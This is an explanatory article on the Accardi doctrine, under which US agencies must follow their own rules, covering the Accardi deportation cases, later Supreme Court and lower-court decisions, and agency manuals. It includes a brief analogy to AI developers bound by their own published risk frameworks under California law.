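# The Accardi doctrine: when government agencies, and AI developers, must follow their own rules

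## The 1954 deportation case and the rule it established

The Accardi doctrine is a principle of American administrative law that requires a government agency to follow its own rules while they remain in force. It can apply even when no statute required the agency to adopt the rule. The agency may amend or repeal the rule through the proper procedure, but it may not simply disregard it in a particular case. The name comes from *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a five-to-four Supreme Court decision about an Italian immigrant whom the Attorney General wanted to deport.

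Judges now treat the principle as elementary. In *Reuters Ltd. v. F.C.C.* (1986), Judge Kenneth Starr wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that it lies "at the foundation of the modern administrative state". However, *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos, 2023) finds that the Supreme Court has all but abandoned the doctrine, while lower courts apply it freely, sometimes in ways the Supreme Court's cases do not support.

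### Agencies, regulations and judicial review

An agency is a government body that carries out a statute. Congress often legislates in broad terms and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules, decide individual cases (who receives a licence or a benefit, for instance) and act against people who break the law. A regulation, which lawyers also call a legislative rule, is an agency rule with the force of law. An agency usually adopts one only after publishing a proposal and considering the public's comments. Agencies also issue guidance, such as manuals, memoranda and policy statements, without that procedure. It is less clear whether guidance ever binds the agency that wrote it.

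The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the general rules for how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, and for how courts review their actions. It applies to "each authority of the Government of the United States" except Congress, the courts and, under a later Supreme Court ruling, the President. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains that the APA lets people harmed by an agency's final action sue in federal court, unless another statute bars the suit or the law leaves the matter wholly to the agency's discretion. Section 706 directs the court to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action on several grounds, including that the action is arbitrary, that it exceeds the power Congress gave the agency, or that the agency acted "without observance of procedure required by law".

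A court that rules for the challenger can usually order vacatur, which cancels the legal effect of the agency's action, and remand, which sends the matter back to the agency to decide again. Courts commonly order both, but in limited circumstances they remand without vacatur, leaving the flawed action in force while the agency fixes it. Vacatur applies to the decision itself, unlike an injunction, which orders people to do something or stop doing it.

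Since 2018 the Justice Department has questioned whether the words "set aside" authorise vacatur. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) traces the argument and notes that the Supreme Court has never resolved it. The dispute is sharpest over regulations that apply to millions of people, because one successful plaintiff can free everyone else from the rule. It matters much less when the agency has made a decision about one person, as in Accardi's case.

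Accardi's own case began with a petition for habeas corpus, not a suit under the APA. Habeas corpus is the old procedure by which a person in custody makes the government justify the detention before a judge.

### Accardi's application and the Attorney General's list

Joseph Accardi entered the United States from Canada by train in 1932, without an immigration inspection or a visa, and never disputed that this made him deportable. The government began proceedings against him in 1947, and in 1948 he applied for suspension of deportation under the Immigration Act of 1917. The Act provided that the Attorney General "may" let a deportable immigrant stay if the applicant had shown good moral character for the previous five years and met one of two further conditions. Either deportation would cause serious economic harm to a spouse, parent or minor child who was a citizen or legal resident, or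 the applicant had lived in the country continuously for seven years and was living there on July 1, 1948.

By the time officials ruled on the application, Accardi had lived in the country for about twenty years, had married a legal resident and had a small child born in America. He also had a criminal conviction from 1934, and in the view of the Second Circuit in *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1953), he had only tenuously explained his wealth.

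The word "may" gave the Attorney General a free choice. An applicant who met every condition still had no right to stay, and the Act did not require the Attorney General to hold a hearing before refusing. But successive Attorneys General had bound themselves to a procedure by regulation. Applications went first to a hearing officer, then to the Commissioner of Immigration, and then to the Board of Immigration Appeals. The Attorney General appointed the Board's members and could dismiss them at will, but the regulation required the Board to exercise "such discretion and power conferred upon the Attorney General by law" as each appeal called for. The Board's decision was final unless the Attorney General reviewed it, and he could review any case he chose.

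The hearing officer recommended denying Accardi's application in May 1952, and the Acting Commissioner adopted that recommendation on July 7. Accardi appealed to the Board. On October 2, while the appeal was pending, Attorney General James McGranery said at a press conference that he planned to deport certain "unsavory characters." The Board ruled against Accardi on April 3, 1953, in an opinion that discussed only the evidence from his hearings. The government issued the deportation warrant the same day.

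A first habeas petition failed. In mid-May, days before the new date for his removal, Accardi's wife filed a second, with a new allegation. She said that the Attorney General had drawn up a confidential list of one hundred people he wanted to deport, that her husband's name was on it, and that the Justice Department had circulated it to everyone in the Immigration Service and on the Board. She argued that the Board's hearing had therefore been a formality. She had no first-hand knowledge of most of this and pleaded it "upon information and belief", but her side offered to prove that the Commissioner of Immigration had told Accardi's previous lawyer that, because of the list, "We can't do a thing in your case".

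The trial judge refused to hear the evidence, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld him 2–1. The majority saw nothing irregular in the Board's written record. It reasoned that if mere suspicion were enough to reopen such a record, every deportable immigrant would claim suspicion to gain time.

In his dissent, Judge Jerome Frank imagined the Supreme Court secretly telling all lower judges that it would reverse any judgment in favour of certain named people. A trial held after that notice would be a sham, he argued, even if its paperwork was in order. Frank conceded that officials should not have to testify whenever somebody voices a suspicion, but he thought a specific document and a specific remark by the Commissioner were enough to justify a hearing. On the law, he wrote that the regulations bound the Attorney General and his subordinates "while they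 stand".

### The majority's reasoning

The Supreme Court reversed on March 15, 1954. Justice Tom Clark, writing for the majority, started from the premise that the regulations had the force of law, and concluded from their text that the Board had to reach its own judgment. He reasoned that the final review they gave the Attorney General would be pointless if the Board merely announced what the Attorney General had already decided. The regulations also gave the Board "discretion", and a person who has discretion must use it according to "his own understanding and conscience".

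While the regulations stood, the Attorney General had therefore given up any right to "sidestep the Board or dictate its decision". Accardi's petition accused him of doing so. Accardi did not allege an explicit order to refuse the people on the list, but Clark thought it naive to expect one, because the Board's members were the Attorney General's subordinates and he had announced and circulated his view of pending cases. If Accardi could prove the allegation, he should have a new hearing before a Board that disregarded the list.

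The ruling left the Attorney General with a great deal of power over the outcome. He could wait for the Board to decide, then review the case and refuse suspension in his own name. He could also amend the regulations to take future decisions away from the Board. But as long as the regulations gave applicants the Board's independent judgment, he could not substitute his own. The Court objected that the Board might not have exercised any discretion, and Clark stressed that it was not reviewing "the manner in which discretion was exercised".

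The opinion barely explains why a regulation binds the official who issued it, beyond stating that the regulation has the force of law. Merrill (2006), in *The Accardi Principle*, finds hints of three different theories in the Court's cases.

### The dissent

Justice Robert Jackson, joined by Justices Reed, Burton and Minton, argued that Accardi had no legal right for a court to protect. Accardi was in the country illegally, did not contest the deportation order, and sought only mercy. Jackson compared suspension of deportation to a pardon or the commutation of a sentence, which nobody thought a court could supervise. He said that habeas corpus exists to enforce legal rights, and that judges who used it to review an act of grace were taking over a decision that belonged to the executive.

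Jackson also saw the Board as part of the Attorney General's staff rather than as a court or an independent agency. The Attorney General had created it within his own office, chose its members and could overturn everything it did. In Jackson's view, a refusal to suspend deportation was therefore legally the Attorney General's own, whichever subordinate signed it, and proof that the Attorney General had "overinfluenced members of his own staff" could not make it invalid. Jackson doubted that the Attorney General could have given the Board any greater authority. Congress had entrusted this discretion to him alone and had kept a power to overrule him, so Jackson thought it was unlikely to have let him pass the decision to a board that Congress had not created and whose members the Senate had not confirmed.

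The majority did not directly answer that last argument; it only described the regulations as valid. On the rest, the two sides were discussing different rights. Jackson was correct that Accardi had no right to stay, but the majority claimed only that he had a right to the procedure in the regulations, whatever the outcome. Jackson's view was also awkward because it meant the Attorney General could publish a rule giving applicants the Board's own judgment and then withhold it, and no applicant could object. The case returned to the Supreme Court a year later as *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955). Justice Hugo Black, who had voted with the majority the first time, described the first ruling as holding that the Attorney General could not skip the hearings in his regulations, just as he could not if Congress had prescribed them.

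### The 1955 sequel

A federal judge in New York heard Accardi's case without a jury, taking evidence from the Board's members and from McGranery, who had since left office. McGranery testified that there was no list, that his investigation had shown Accardi to be a racketeer, and that he had never discussed the matter with any member of the Board. The members testified that the Attorney General's programme had not influenced them and that they had understood it as a request to deal with certain cases quickly. The judge believed them and dismissed the petition.

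The Second Circuit reversed in *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1955), with each of the three judges reading the Supreme Court's opinion differently. Frank, now writing the lead opinion, accepted that the Board members were honest but thought their superior's announcements must have influenced them unconsciously. Chief Judge Charles Clark thought the inquiry into motives was unnecessary. In his view, Accardi only had to prove that there was a list, that he was on it and that the Board knew, and he had done so. Judge John Marshall Harlan dissented because he thought the issue was whether the Board had made its own decision, and the trial judge had found that it had.

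In May 1955 the Supreme Court adopted Harlan's reading by six votes to two. Harlan, who had joined the Court by then, took no part. Justice Clark wrote that the evidence showed "no list, as such", only a deportation programme that the Attorney General had publicised. One of the Board's five members had known before its decision that the programme covered Accardi, and another "may have known". The other three, including the chairman, learned of it afterwards. Nobody in the Justice Department had approached any member about the case. Given this testimony, the Court held that speculation about "subconscious psychological pressures" was not enough to overturn the trial judge's finding. Accardi had received the hearing that the 1954 decision required and had failed to prove his case.

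Black dissented, joined by Justice Felix Frankfurter, and cited facts that count against the majority's view. On the day the Board ruled, it found that people who knew Accardi considered him a person of good moral character. That same day the new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, issued a press release calling him a racketeer, though the Board had no evidence that he was one. Frank had wondered whether the department had confused Accardi with someone else of the same name. The government could not name anyone in the programme who had finally won suspension. Black also objected that the majority's proof came almost entirely from officials describing their own states of mind, and that those officials could be dismissed by the man whose influence was in question.

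Together, the two decisions establish that a person can hold an agency to the procedure in its rules but has no claim to the result he wants. Justice Clark had warned in 1954 that Accardi, even with a fresh hearing, "may still fail to convince the Board or the Attorney General". Accardi did not get a fresh hearing, because he could not show that the Board had broken the rule. Under Chief Judge Clark's reading, a list known to the Board would have been enough to show this. The Supreme Court required proof that the members had actually surrendered their judgment, and the government held nearly all the evidence on that question.

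### Why the question arises for AI developers

Some private companies must now also follow their own rules. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state law SB 53, requires the largest developers of advanced AI models to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A company is not a federal agency, so the APA does not apply to it, and no court appears to have applied the Accardi doctrine to an AI developer. Any comparison is therefore an argument by analogy, based on some seventy years of decisions about what should happen when an agency breaks its own rules.

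## Why an agency's own rule binds it, and for how long

Justice Clark's opinion in *Accardi* left open why a regulation binds the official who issued it, and courts have since suggested three explanations. The regulation may be law in the same sense as a statute, breaking it may deny someone constitutional due process, or ignoring it may be arbitrary, which the APA forbids. Mastrodimos finds that the lower courts are divided among these views and that some treat the doctrine as an independent ground for suing.

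If the duty came from the Constitution, it would bind state governments as well as federal agencies, and Congress could not abolish it. If it came from the APA, it would apply only to the bodies the Act covers, and Congress could repeal it.

### Regulations as law

The Supreme Court held an agency to its own rule more than twenty years before Accardi's case, in *Arizona Grocery Co. v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway Co.* (1932). After a hearing, the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railway charges, had declared a maximum reasonable rate for certain shipments. The railways charged no more than that rate, but the Commission later decided that its finding had been wrong and ordered them to compensate a shipper who had paid too much.

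The Court refused to enforce that order. When the Commission set a rate for the future, it used power that Congress had delegated, and its decision had "the force of a statute". When it later heard the shipper's claim, it was acting much like a court, and in that role it could not ignore the rate or repeal it retroactively. The Commission could still set a lower maximum for future shipments.

This reasoning fits Accardi's case well, since the Attorney General had also made general rules under power from Congress and was then deciding an individual case. *Service v. Dulles* (1957) was a harder test, because the statute gave the official almost unlimited freedom. John Service had been a Foreign Service officer for sixteen years, ten of them in China. In 1945 the government arrested him for giving copies of his reports to the editor of the magazine *Amerasia*, but a grand jury refused to indict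 him. The State Department then investigated his loyalty repeatedly and cleared him each time. Its Loyalty Security Board last did so in July 1951, and the Deputy Under Secretary approved the finding. A separate board at the Civil Service Commission held its own hearing, found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and on December 13 advised Secretary of State Dean Acheson to remove him. Acheson dismissed him the same day. He later swore that he had not read the testimony and had "made no independent judgment on the record".

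Acheson relied on the McCarran Rider, a clause in the annual funding laws that let the Secretary dismiss any employee "in his absolute discretion". The department's regulations gave him much less discretion. Under the 1949 version, a decision by the Deputy Under Secretary in the employee's favour closed the case. The 1951 version allowed a decision only after consideration of "the complete file, arguments, briefs, and testimony presented". The government argued that the regulations did not cover dismissals under the Rider. The lower courts had gone further and concluded that the Secretary could not limit his own power by regulation, because Congress wanted him to be able to dismiss people summarily.

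Justice Harlan, writing for the Court, disagreed on both points and held the dismissal invalid. The department had told Congress that it considered the Rider subject to procedural limits, and Congress had kept re-enacting the Rider without changing it. Harlan wrote that the Secretary did not have to adopt stricter procedures, but once he had, he could not "proceed without regard to them" while the regulations remained unchanged.

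The ruling partly answers Justice Jackson, who had doubted in 1954 that an official could limit a discretion Congress had entrusted to him alone. Harlan relied partly on Congress having known about the regulations and left them alone, so his answer is weaker where Congress has been silent. He also said little about where the duty to follow regulations comes from. The government had accepted that *Accardi* would decide the case if the regulations applied and Acheson had broken them.

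### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment places the same limit on the states. Several early cases about agency rules also involved a threat to someone's liberty, so it is hard to tell how much each result depended on the agency breaking its rule.

In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), the government wanted to deport the union leader Harry Bridges over alleged links to the Communist Party. When a witness's testimony differed from an earlier statement, immigration rules let officials use that statement as evidence only if investigators had recorded it under oath and asked the witness to sign it. Officials used unsworn statements against Bridges anyway. The Supreme Court held that a person facing deportation may insist that the agency follow its rules. It overturned the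 deportation order because the statements were crucial to the finding that Bridges had been a party member, and the evidence on that point was close.

A federal trial court in Washington surveyed these cases in *Wilkinson v. Legal Services Corp.* (1998). It read the *Bridges* opinion as not quite holding that the broken rule was enough by itself, because the Court had also stressed how much liberty Bridges stood to lose. Accardi's case went further, since he admitted he was deportable and asked only for leniency. Clark nevertheless wrote that a new hearing would give him "that due process required by the regulations". Some judges took the phrase literally. In *Hollingsworth v. Balcom*, a federal appeals court described the 1954 *Accardi* decision as holding that the department's failure to follow its regulations denied due process.

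Later cases make that reading hard to defend. Service won even though he had no liberty or property interest in a job from which the Secretary could dismiss him at will. In *Olim v. Wakinekona* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a state does not create a protected interest merely by adopting procedures it had no duty to adopt. *Wilkinson* also points out a logical problem. Even if a regulation did create a protected interest, a court applying the Due Process Clause would decide for itself what procedure the Constitution required, and that might be much less than the regulation promised.

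The Supreme Court addressed the constitutional theory most directly in *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978). A student, citing *Accardi* and *Service*, claimed that a state university had broken its own evaluation procedures. The Court replied in a footnote that those cases state "principles of federal administrative law rather than of constitutional law," so they do not bind the states. It gave no reasons, but two years earlier, in *Bishop v. Wood*, it had said that the Constitution could not feasibly require federal courts to review every mistaken personnel decision by a public agency. A person who has lost no protected liberty or property, and complains only that a state agency ignored its own rule, must therefore rely on that state's administrative law.

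The judge in *Wilkinson* still thought that the Constitution played a part. Without it, Congress could pass a statute freeing officials, but no one else, from any duty to obey the law. But if every broken regulation violated the Constitution, an agency would commit a more serious wrong by breaking a rule it had adopted voluntarily than by breaking an Act of Congress. The judge's solution was to treat officials' duty to obey the law as a general constitutional principle, but to require a person who sues to identify the specific law that the official broke. This avoids both problems but leaves the court to decide which of an agency's rules count as law.

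### The ban on arbitrary action

Lawyers now usually bring these claims under the APA. The National Immigration Project's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026), filed for a group of young immigrants and two organisations that assist them, cites some of the authority for treating a broken rule as arbitrary action. In *INS v. Yang* (1996), for example, the Supreme Court said that if an agency announces and follows a general policy for using its discretion, a later irrational departure from that policy could be unlawful under the APA. In 2020 the federal appeals court in New York wrote that the APA lets people sue when agencies fail to follow their own policies.

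The doctrine cannot have begun with the Act, though, because the Supreme Court decided *Arizona Grocery* and *Bridges* before Congress passed it, and Accardi sued by habeas corpus. Service apparently asked for review under the Act, but the Court ruled for him without relying on it. According to Mastrodimos, the Court did not suggest until 1979 that the Act was relevant.

*Yellin v. United States* (1963) fits the theory even less well, because the APA does not apply to Congress. Yellin had asked to testify in private before the House Committee on Un-American Activities, and the committee broke its own rules in dealing with his request. The Supreme Court held that this gave him a defence to a charge of contempt of Congress.

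A claim can also fail because the Act bars courts from reviewing decisions left wholly to an agency's discretion. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Court held that this bar covered the CIA director's power to dismiss employees, except where an employee raised a constitutional claim. An agency's own rule for such decisions may give courts the legal standard that the statute lacks. The CIA conceded that courts could have reviewed the dismissal if the agency had broken binding regulations. The Court did not have to decide the point, because the appeals court had found that the CIA's regulations did not limit the director's discretion.

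### Merrill's restatement

Merrill proposes to clear up the confusion by asking whether the agency's rule is legislative, meaning that it has the force of law. Administrative law already has criteria for deciding this, and Merrill would use them to determine which rules bind the agency. The APA and the Due Process Clause then determine how a court enforces a binding rule.

According to Mastrodimos, Merrill thinks these rules bind the agency that wrote them because they resemble statutes. A statute binds the people who enact it, enforce it and judge cases under it, as well as the people it regulates. An agency's power to make rules comes entirely from statutes, so its rules should bind everyone in the same way. Merrill concedes that this principle isn't written in the Constitution or any statute. He calls it a founding assumption of the legal system, constitutional only "in the small 'c' sense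 of the term".

One objection is that courts usually let an agency decline to enforce a regulation against a company, so it is not obvious why they should enforce one against the agency. Mastrodimos answers that an agency has a conflict of interest when a rule applies to itself. Because it both makes and applies rules, it could impose a rule on everyone else and quietly exempt itself. The Constitution reduces that danger for statutes by having another branch enforce them, but for regulations the courts have to provide the safeguard.

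Merrill's approach can explain cases that due process cannot. In *Sierra Club v. Leavitt* (2005), an environmental group sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for missing a deadline in its own regulation, under which the agency "shall" propose any controls on toxic pollutants from vehicles by July 1, 2003. The EPA replied that the Clean Air Act required it only to revise these standards "from time to time", so its deadline must be equally flexible. A federal trial court disagreed, because the duty came from the regulation, not the Act. The Sierra Club could hardly have claimed a personal right to a future air-pollution rule, but the regulation was properly adopted and its wording was mandatory.

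The restatement is harder to reconcile with decisions that hold agencies to internal manuals. It also drew on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to some agency readings of unclear statutes, and the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. That probably doesn't weaken the argument much, since courts still have to decide which agency rules have the force of law.

### The rule binds only while it stands

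None of these theories would make a regulation permanent. In *U.S. v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court applied the same time limit that Clark and Harlan had stated. The Watergate Special Prosecutor had subpoenaed tape recordings, and President Richard Nixon asked the courts to quash the subpoena. He argued, among other things, that no court could decide the matter because it was a dispute within the executive branch.

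The Attorney General had issued a regulation giving the Special Prosecutor unusual job security and explicit power to contest the President's claims of executive privilege, the right to keep certain communications confidential. The Court cited *Accardi* and held that the regulation bound the executive branch while it remained in effect. It accepted that the Attorney General could in theory amend or revoke the regulation, but he had not done so, and the courts could therefore hear the dispute. To escape the regulation, an administration would have had to repeal it openly and take the political consequences.

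Repealing a rule generally has effect only for the future, as the railway case shows. It is less clear which version applies when an agency amends a rule during a case. The State Department revised its regulations after it began proceedings against Service but before Acheson dismissed him. Service wanted the Court to apply the old version, and the government preferred the new one. The Court found that Acheson had violated both, so it did not have to decide which applied.

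A change of government does not end the obligation either. In 2016, under President Obama, the EPA issued new guidelines on emissions from landfills. Under a 1975 regulation, the agency then had to issue a federal plan by November 30, 2017. By then President Trump was in office, and the EPA missed the date. When several states sued, Mastrodimos reports, the agency admitted that its deadline was mandatory and argued only that it lacked the resources to meet the states' proposed timetable. The court ordered it to review the states' plans and issue the federal one.

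### How an agency changes course

A regulation is much harder to withdraw than guidance. To repeal one, an agency normally has to go through the same public notice and comment process that it used to adopt it. Mastrodimos cites an estimate that this takes one to two years for significant rules, measured from the date of the proposal, and notes that it can cost millions of dollars. The agency must also give a reasoned explanation, and courts have often cancelled agency decisions because the explanation was inadequate.

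An agency that wants to be rid of a rule quickly cannot count on a court to cancel it. In 2024 the EPA tightened its air-quality standard for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, and industry groups and several states challenged it. After the Trump administration took over, the EPA asked the federal appeals court in Washington to vacate the rule, arguing that it was arbitrary and exceeded the agency's legal powers. *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*, a round-up of that court's decisions on the Notice & Comment blog, reports that the judges examined the statute and the evidence and rejected both the challenges and the agency's request.

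The duty to explain a change is called the change-in-position doctrine. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a stricter policy on swearing in broadcasts. It held that an agency does not have to persuade a court that its new policy is better than the old one, but must give good reasons for the new policy and acknowledge the change. The Court applied the doctrine again in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), which concerned the Food and Drug Administration's refusal to authorise flavoured e-cigarette products. An agency must "display awareness that it is changing position", explain the change and consider whether people have seriously relied on the old policy.

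The Accardi doctrine applies when an agency disregards a rule it has left in place, while the change-in-position doctrine applies when the agency replaces the rule. The two overlap when an agency changes its practice without saying so. The *Fox* opinion cited the Watergate tapes case for the point that an agency may not simply disregard "rules that are still on the books".

A current case about young immigrants tests how far the two doctrines go together. In 2022 the federal immigration service began shielding certain children from deportation while they waited for visas. State courts had found that a parent had abused, neglected or abandoned these children. According to the National Immigration Project, about 200,000 people had received this protection before the service quietly stopped considering new cases around April 2025. It formally ended the policy that June. A federal trial judge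 in New York found that the repeal was probably arbitrary and suspended it, but declined to restore the policy manual's instruction that officers treat a child's status as a strong factor in favour of protection.

According to the plaintiffs, the judge thought that the Accardi doctrine barred the service from departing from the manual while it was in effect, but that the change-in-position doctrine did not apply when the service rewrote it. The plaintiffs argued on appeal in April 2026 that this was a false distinction, because both doctrines forbid an agency from irrationally abandoning a policy when individual rights are at stake. Their argument has some force, because on the judge's view an agency that ignores a passage in its manual acts unlawfully, but could delete that passage without giving any reason. However, in the *Wages* case the Supreme Court expressly left open whether an agency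 must justify abandoning a position that it first took in nonbinding guidance. The plaintiffs say that this manual is different because it binds the officers who decide cases.

The change-in-position doctrine does not apply to every real change. A Louisiana health insurer asked the federal Medicare agency to recalculate its quality rating by a different method. The agency agreed, but the rating stayed the same. After other changes later on, the old method would have given the insurer a higher score. The insurer sued, arguing among other things that the agency had never properly justified the switch. Notice & Comment reports that the appeals court in Washington held that the doctrine does not cover an agency that merely accommodates a regulated company's own request.

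### Why agencies limit their own freedom

An agency may have good reasons to write a rule even though it could avoid being bound by never writing one. *Agency Self-Regulation* (Magill, 2009) studies rules and guidelines by which an agency limits its own discretion when no statute, court order or presidential command requires it to. The limit may be substantive, as when an agency specifies which business practices it will treat as deceptive, or procedural, as when it promises a hearing that the law does not require. Magill considers such measures very common, though agencies with similar jobs make different choices. For instance, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had both published guidelines on how they would judge mergers, while the Federal Communications Commission, which also reviews some mergers, had not.

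Magill identifies several ways an agency can benefit from regulating itself. Rules help its leaders control subordinates who apply a policy in thousands of cases. They can also give outsiders a reason to rely on the policy and protect it from political superiors or a later administration. Self-regulation can help the agency build a reputation and produce information it needs. Some of these benefits depend on the agency being unable to change the rule too easily, and the prospect of court enforcement makes its commitment more believable.

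Mastrodimos gives an example from 2020, when the EPA set a procedure for coal plants that wanted approval for their waste ponds. Owners had to apply by November 30, and the agency promised a decision within sixty days. It warned them to be ready to close a pond if it rejected the application. No law required the EPA to set the sixty-day deadline, but doing so gave environmental groups a basis for suing if it delayed, which made the warning to the plants more credible.

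Officials can also use the technique against their successors. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term, the health department published a rule under which its regulations would expire unless the department reviewed them by set dates. The next administration would have had to devote a great deal of staff time to the reviews or let regulations lapse. The Biden administration postponed the rule and then repealed it in May 2022, before it took effect.

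## Which documents bind: regulations, manuals and plans

The Accardi doctrine most clearly applies to a regulation that an agency adopted after public comment and that says the agency "shall" do something by a certain date. Merrill would confine the doctrine to rules with the force of law. Courts have gone further and have sometimes held agencies to manuals, memoranda and agreements that never went out for comment. They have no single test for this, but they look at how the agency adopted the document, how firmly it worded the passage in question, whether the passage protects individuals, and sometimes whether the agency disclaimed any legal effect.

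How an agency adopted a rule is the best evidence of whether it meant to make law, but courts also consider the rule's content. Gray (2014), in *Manual Override?*, explains that in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) the Supreme Court asked whether the agency had followed the procedure Congress prescribed for making binding rules, and whether the rule affected "individual rights and obligations".

Wording matters because an agency can write a policy that leaves it free to decide otherwise. Metzger and Stack (2017), in *Internal Administrative Law*, describe how the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, judges whether an internal policy is firm enough for a court to apply. The court looks for the agency's intention in the policy's language, its context and any outside evidence. In *Clifford v. Pena* (1996), unions challenged a waiver that let an American shipping company use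 foreign-built vessels under foreign flags. The statute gave the Maritime Administration unrestricted power over waivers, so it offered the court no standard for judging the decision. But the agency had earlier issued guidance listing the factors it would consider, and the court held that this list made the decision reviewable.

Since the early 1990s, agencies have tried to prevent such results with standard disclaimers that a document creates no enforceable rights or does not bind the agency. Metzger and Stack report that some courts disregard a disclaimer when the rest of the document is written as if it were binding. In their example, the D.C. Circuit struck down EPA guidance in 2000 despite its disclaimer. That case was about whether the guidance was valid, so it doesn't settle whether a disclaimer protects an agency that breaks its own manual.

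### Two Supreme Court decisions on manuals

The strongest authority for enforcing a manual is *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974). Ruiz, a member of the Papago tribe, had moved from his Arizona reservation to an Indian community nearby. When a strike closed the mine where he worked, he applied to the Bureau of Indian Affairs for general assistance. The Bureau refused because its manual limited this benefit to Indians living "on reservations". The manual also required the Bureau to publish its eligibility rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but the Bureau had never published the limit.

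The Supreme Court held that the Bureau could not use the unpublished rule to deny benefits to otherwise eligible people. It wrote that where individual rights are affected, "it is incumbent upon agencies to follow their own procedures", even if those procedures are stricter than the law would otherwise require.

The APA also required the Bureau to publish rules of this kind, so the Court could have ruled for Ruiz without relying on the manual. Some scholars have therefore dismissed the passage as dictum, a remark unnecessary to the result that does not bind later courts. According to Gray, Kenneth Culp Davis, a leading scholar of the period, thought administrative law would benefit if that part of the opinion "could be erased from the reports". But in 1993 the Court itself cited *Ruiz* as holding that an agency's breach of its internal procedures invalidated its action.

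In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to enforce the Claims Manual of the Social Security Administration (SSA). In June 1974 Hansen met for about fifteen minutes with Don Connelly, an SSA field representative, and asked whether she could receive "mother's insurance benefits". Connelly wrongly told her that she could not. She later testified that he said this was because she had been divorced when her husband died. The manual instructed representatives to advise anyone unsure of their eligibility to apply in writing, but Connelly did not, and Hansen left without applying.

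She learned of the mistake in May 1975 and applied. The agency paid her benefits and twelve months of arrears, the most the statute allowed. She also wanted the arrears she would have received if she had applied at the interview. But the statute gave benefits only to a person who "has filed application", and a regulation required the application to be in writing. The Second Circuit agreed with the government that the manual was not legally binding, but held that Connelly's mistake and his neglect of the manual estopped the government, so it could not use the missing application against her.

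The Supreme Court reversed without a full hearing. It wrote that the Claims Manual "has no legal force, and it does not bind the SSA". Thousands of employees used the thirteen-volume manual, including hundreds who answered countless oral questions each year. The Court reasoned that if one minor lapse were enough to excuse an applicant from the written-application rule, any employee's failure to follow an instruction could prevent the government from enforcing the rule.

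Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, dissented and compared the case to *Ruiz*. Marshall argued that Connelly had a duty to advise applicants, and that an applicant who knew nothing of the Social Security laws would naturally trust what he told her. In his view, the government was responsible for her failure to apply.

The two decisions can be reconciled, because the manuals played different roles. Ruiz used the manual to stop the Bureau from applying a rule that it had never published. Hansen needed her manual to overcome a condition that Congress had written into the statute and a valid regulation had spelled out. On this view, *Hansen* establishes only that a breach of a manual cannot excuse someone from a statute or regulation. But the Court in *Hansen* went further by saying that the manual had "no legal force", and it did not discuss *Ruiz*. Metzger and Stack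 conclude that the status of *Ruiz* "remains unclear", since the Court has neither followed it consistently nor overruled it.

### The lower courts after *Ruiz*

The D.C. Circuit took a broad view of *Ruiz* in *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration* (1985). The federal Law Enforcement Assistance Administration (LEAA) and ACTION, a federal volunteer agency, had set up a programme to fund local crime prevention. They signed a memorandum of agreement that provided for joint decisions, announced the programme in the Federal Register, and issued a guideline manual. In the manual, they told applicants that the heads of both agencies would approve or disapprove each application.

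Massachusetts Fair Share applied for money for an arson-prevention project run through ten neighbourhood organisations in Boston. Staff from LEAA and ACTION ranked it fifteenth among thirty semi-finalists, and the heads of the two agencies together chose it as one of eleven finalists, subject to settling "remaining minor programmatic and financial issues". LEAA went on investigating the application without ACTION. Nearly three months later, ACTION's director asked LEAA's administrator to complete the grant. The administrator instead wrote a letter rejecting the application on six grounds, which ACTION's director refused to sign.

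The D.C. Circuit held that LEAA could not reject the application alone. It said the duty to follow self-imposed rules comes from "the concept of fair play" and is not limited to formal regulations. LEAA argued that the agencies had never made a final award, but the court replied that they had jointly made a conditional decision, which neither could withdraw without the other. The judges did not consider whether LEAA's six reasons were sound. As in *Accardi*, the applicant won the right to a decision by the proper officials, not the benefit itself.

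Other courts have been more reluctant, and they have disagreed about Social Security's Hearings, Appeals, and Litigation Law Manual (HALLEX), which tells the agency's judges and staff how to handle disputes over disability benefits. According to Gray, HALLEX is unusually important because the agency decides too many cases to guide its judges through published precedents. In 2012, the agency's internal appeals body processed about 166,000 requests for review.

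Winston Moore applied for disability benefits after injuring his knee and leg in 1988. After repeated denials and appeals, his case came before the same administrative law judge for a third time, although HALLEX required the agency to assign a different judge at that stage. The judge denied the claim again, and Moore asked the courts for a new hearing before someone else. In *Moore v. Apfel* (2000), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that HALLEX lacks the force of law and does not bind the agency. The court refused to examine whether the agency had violated the manual.

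The Third Circuit also treats HALLEX as unenforceable. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agrees that the manual lacks the force of law, but Gray reports that the court will send a case back if a breach of the manual prejudiced the claimant. Gray considers the split partly a misunderstanding, since none of these courts treats HALLEX as law. The difference still matters in practice, because a claimant in Moore's position could at least argue in the Fifth Circuit that a third hearing before the same judge had harmed his case.

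Gray prefers the Fifth Circuit's approach, partly because agencies often ask courts to give weight to their informal interpretations of their own rules, including those in manuals. If a manual can count in the agency's favour, Gray argues, a claimant should be able to rely on it when the agency departs from it. This argument gives a court a reason to ask why the agency ignored its manual, though it doesn't make the manual binding.

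### The pilot in Vietnam

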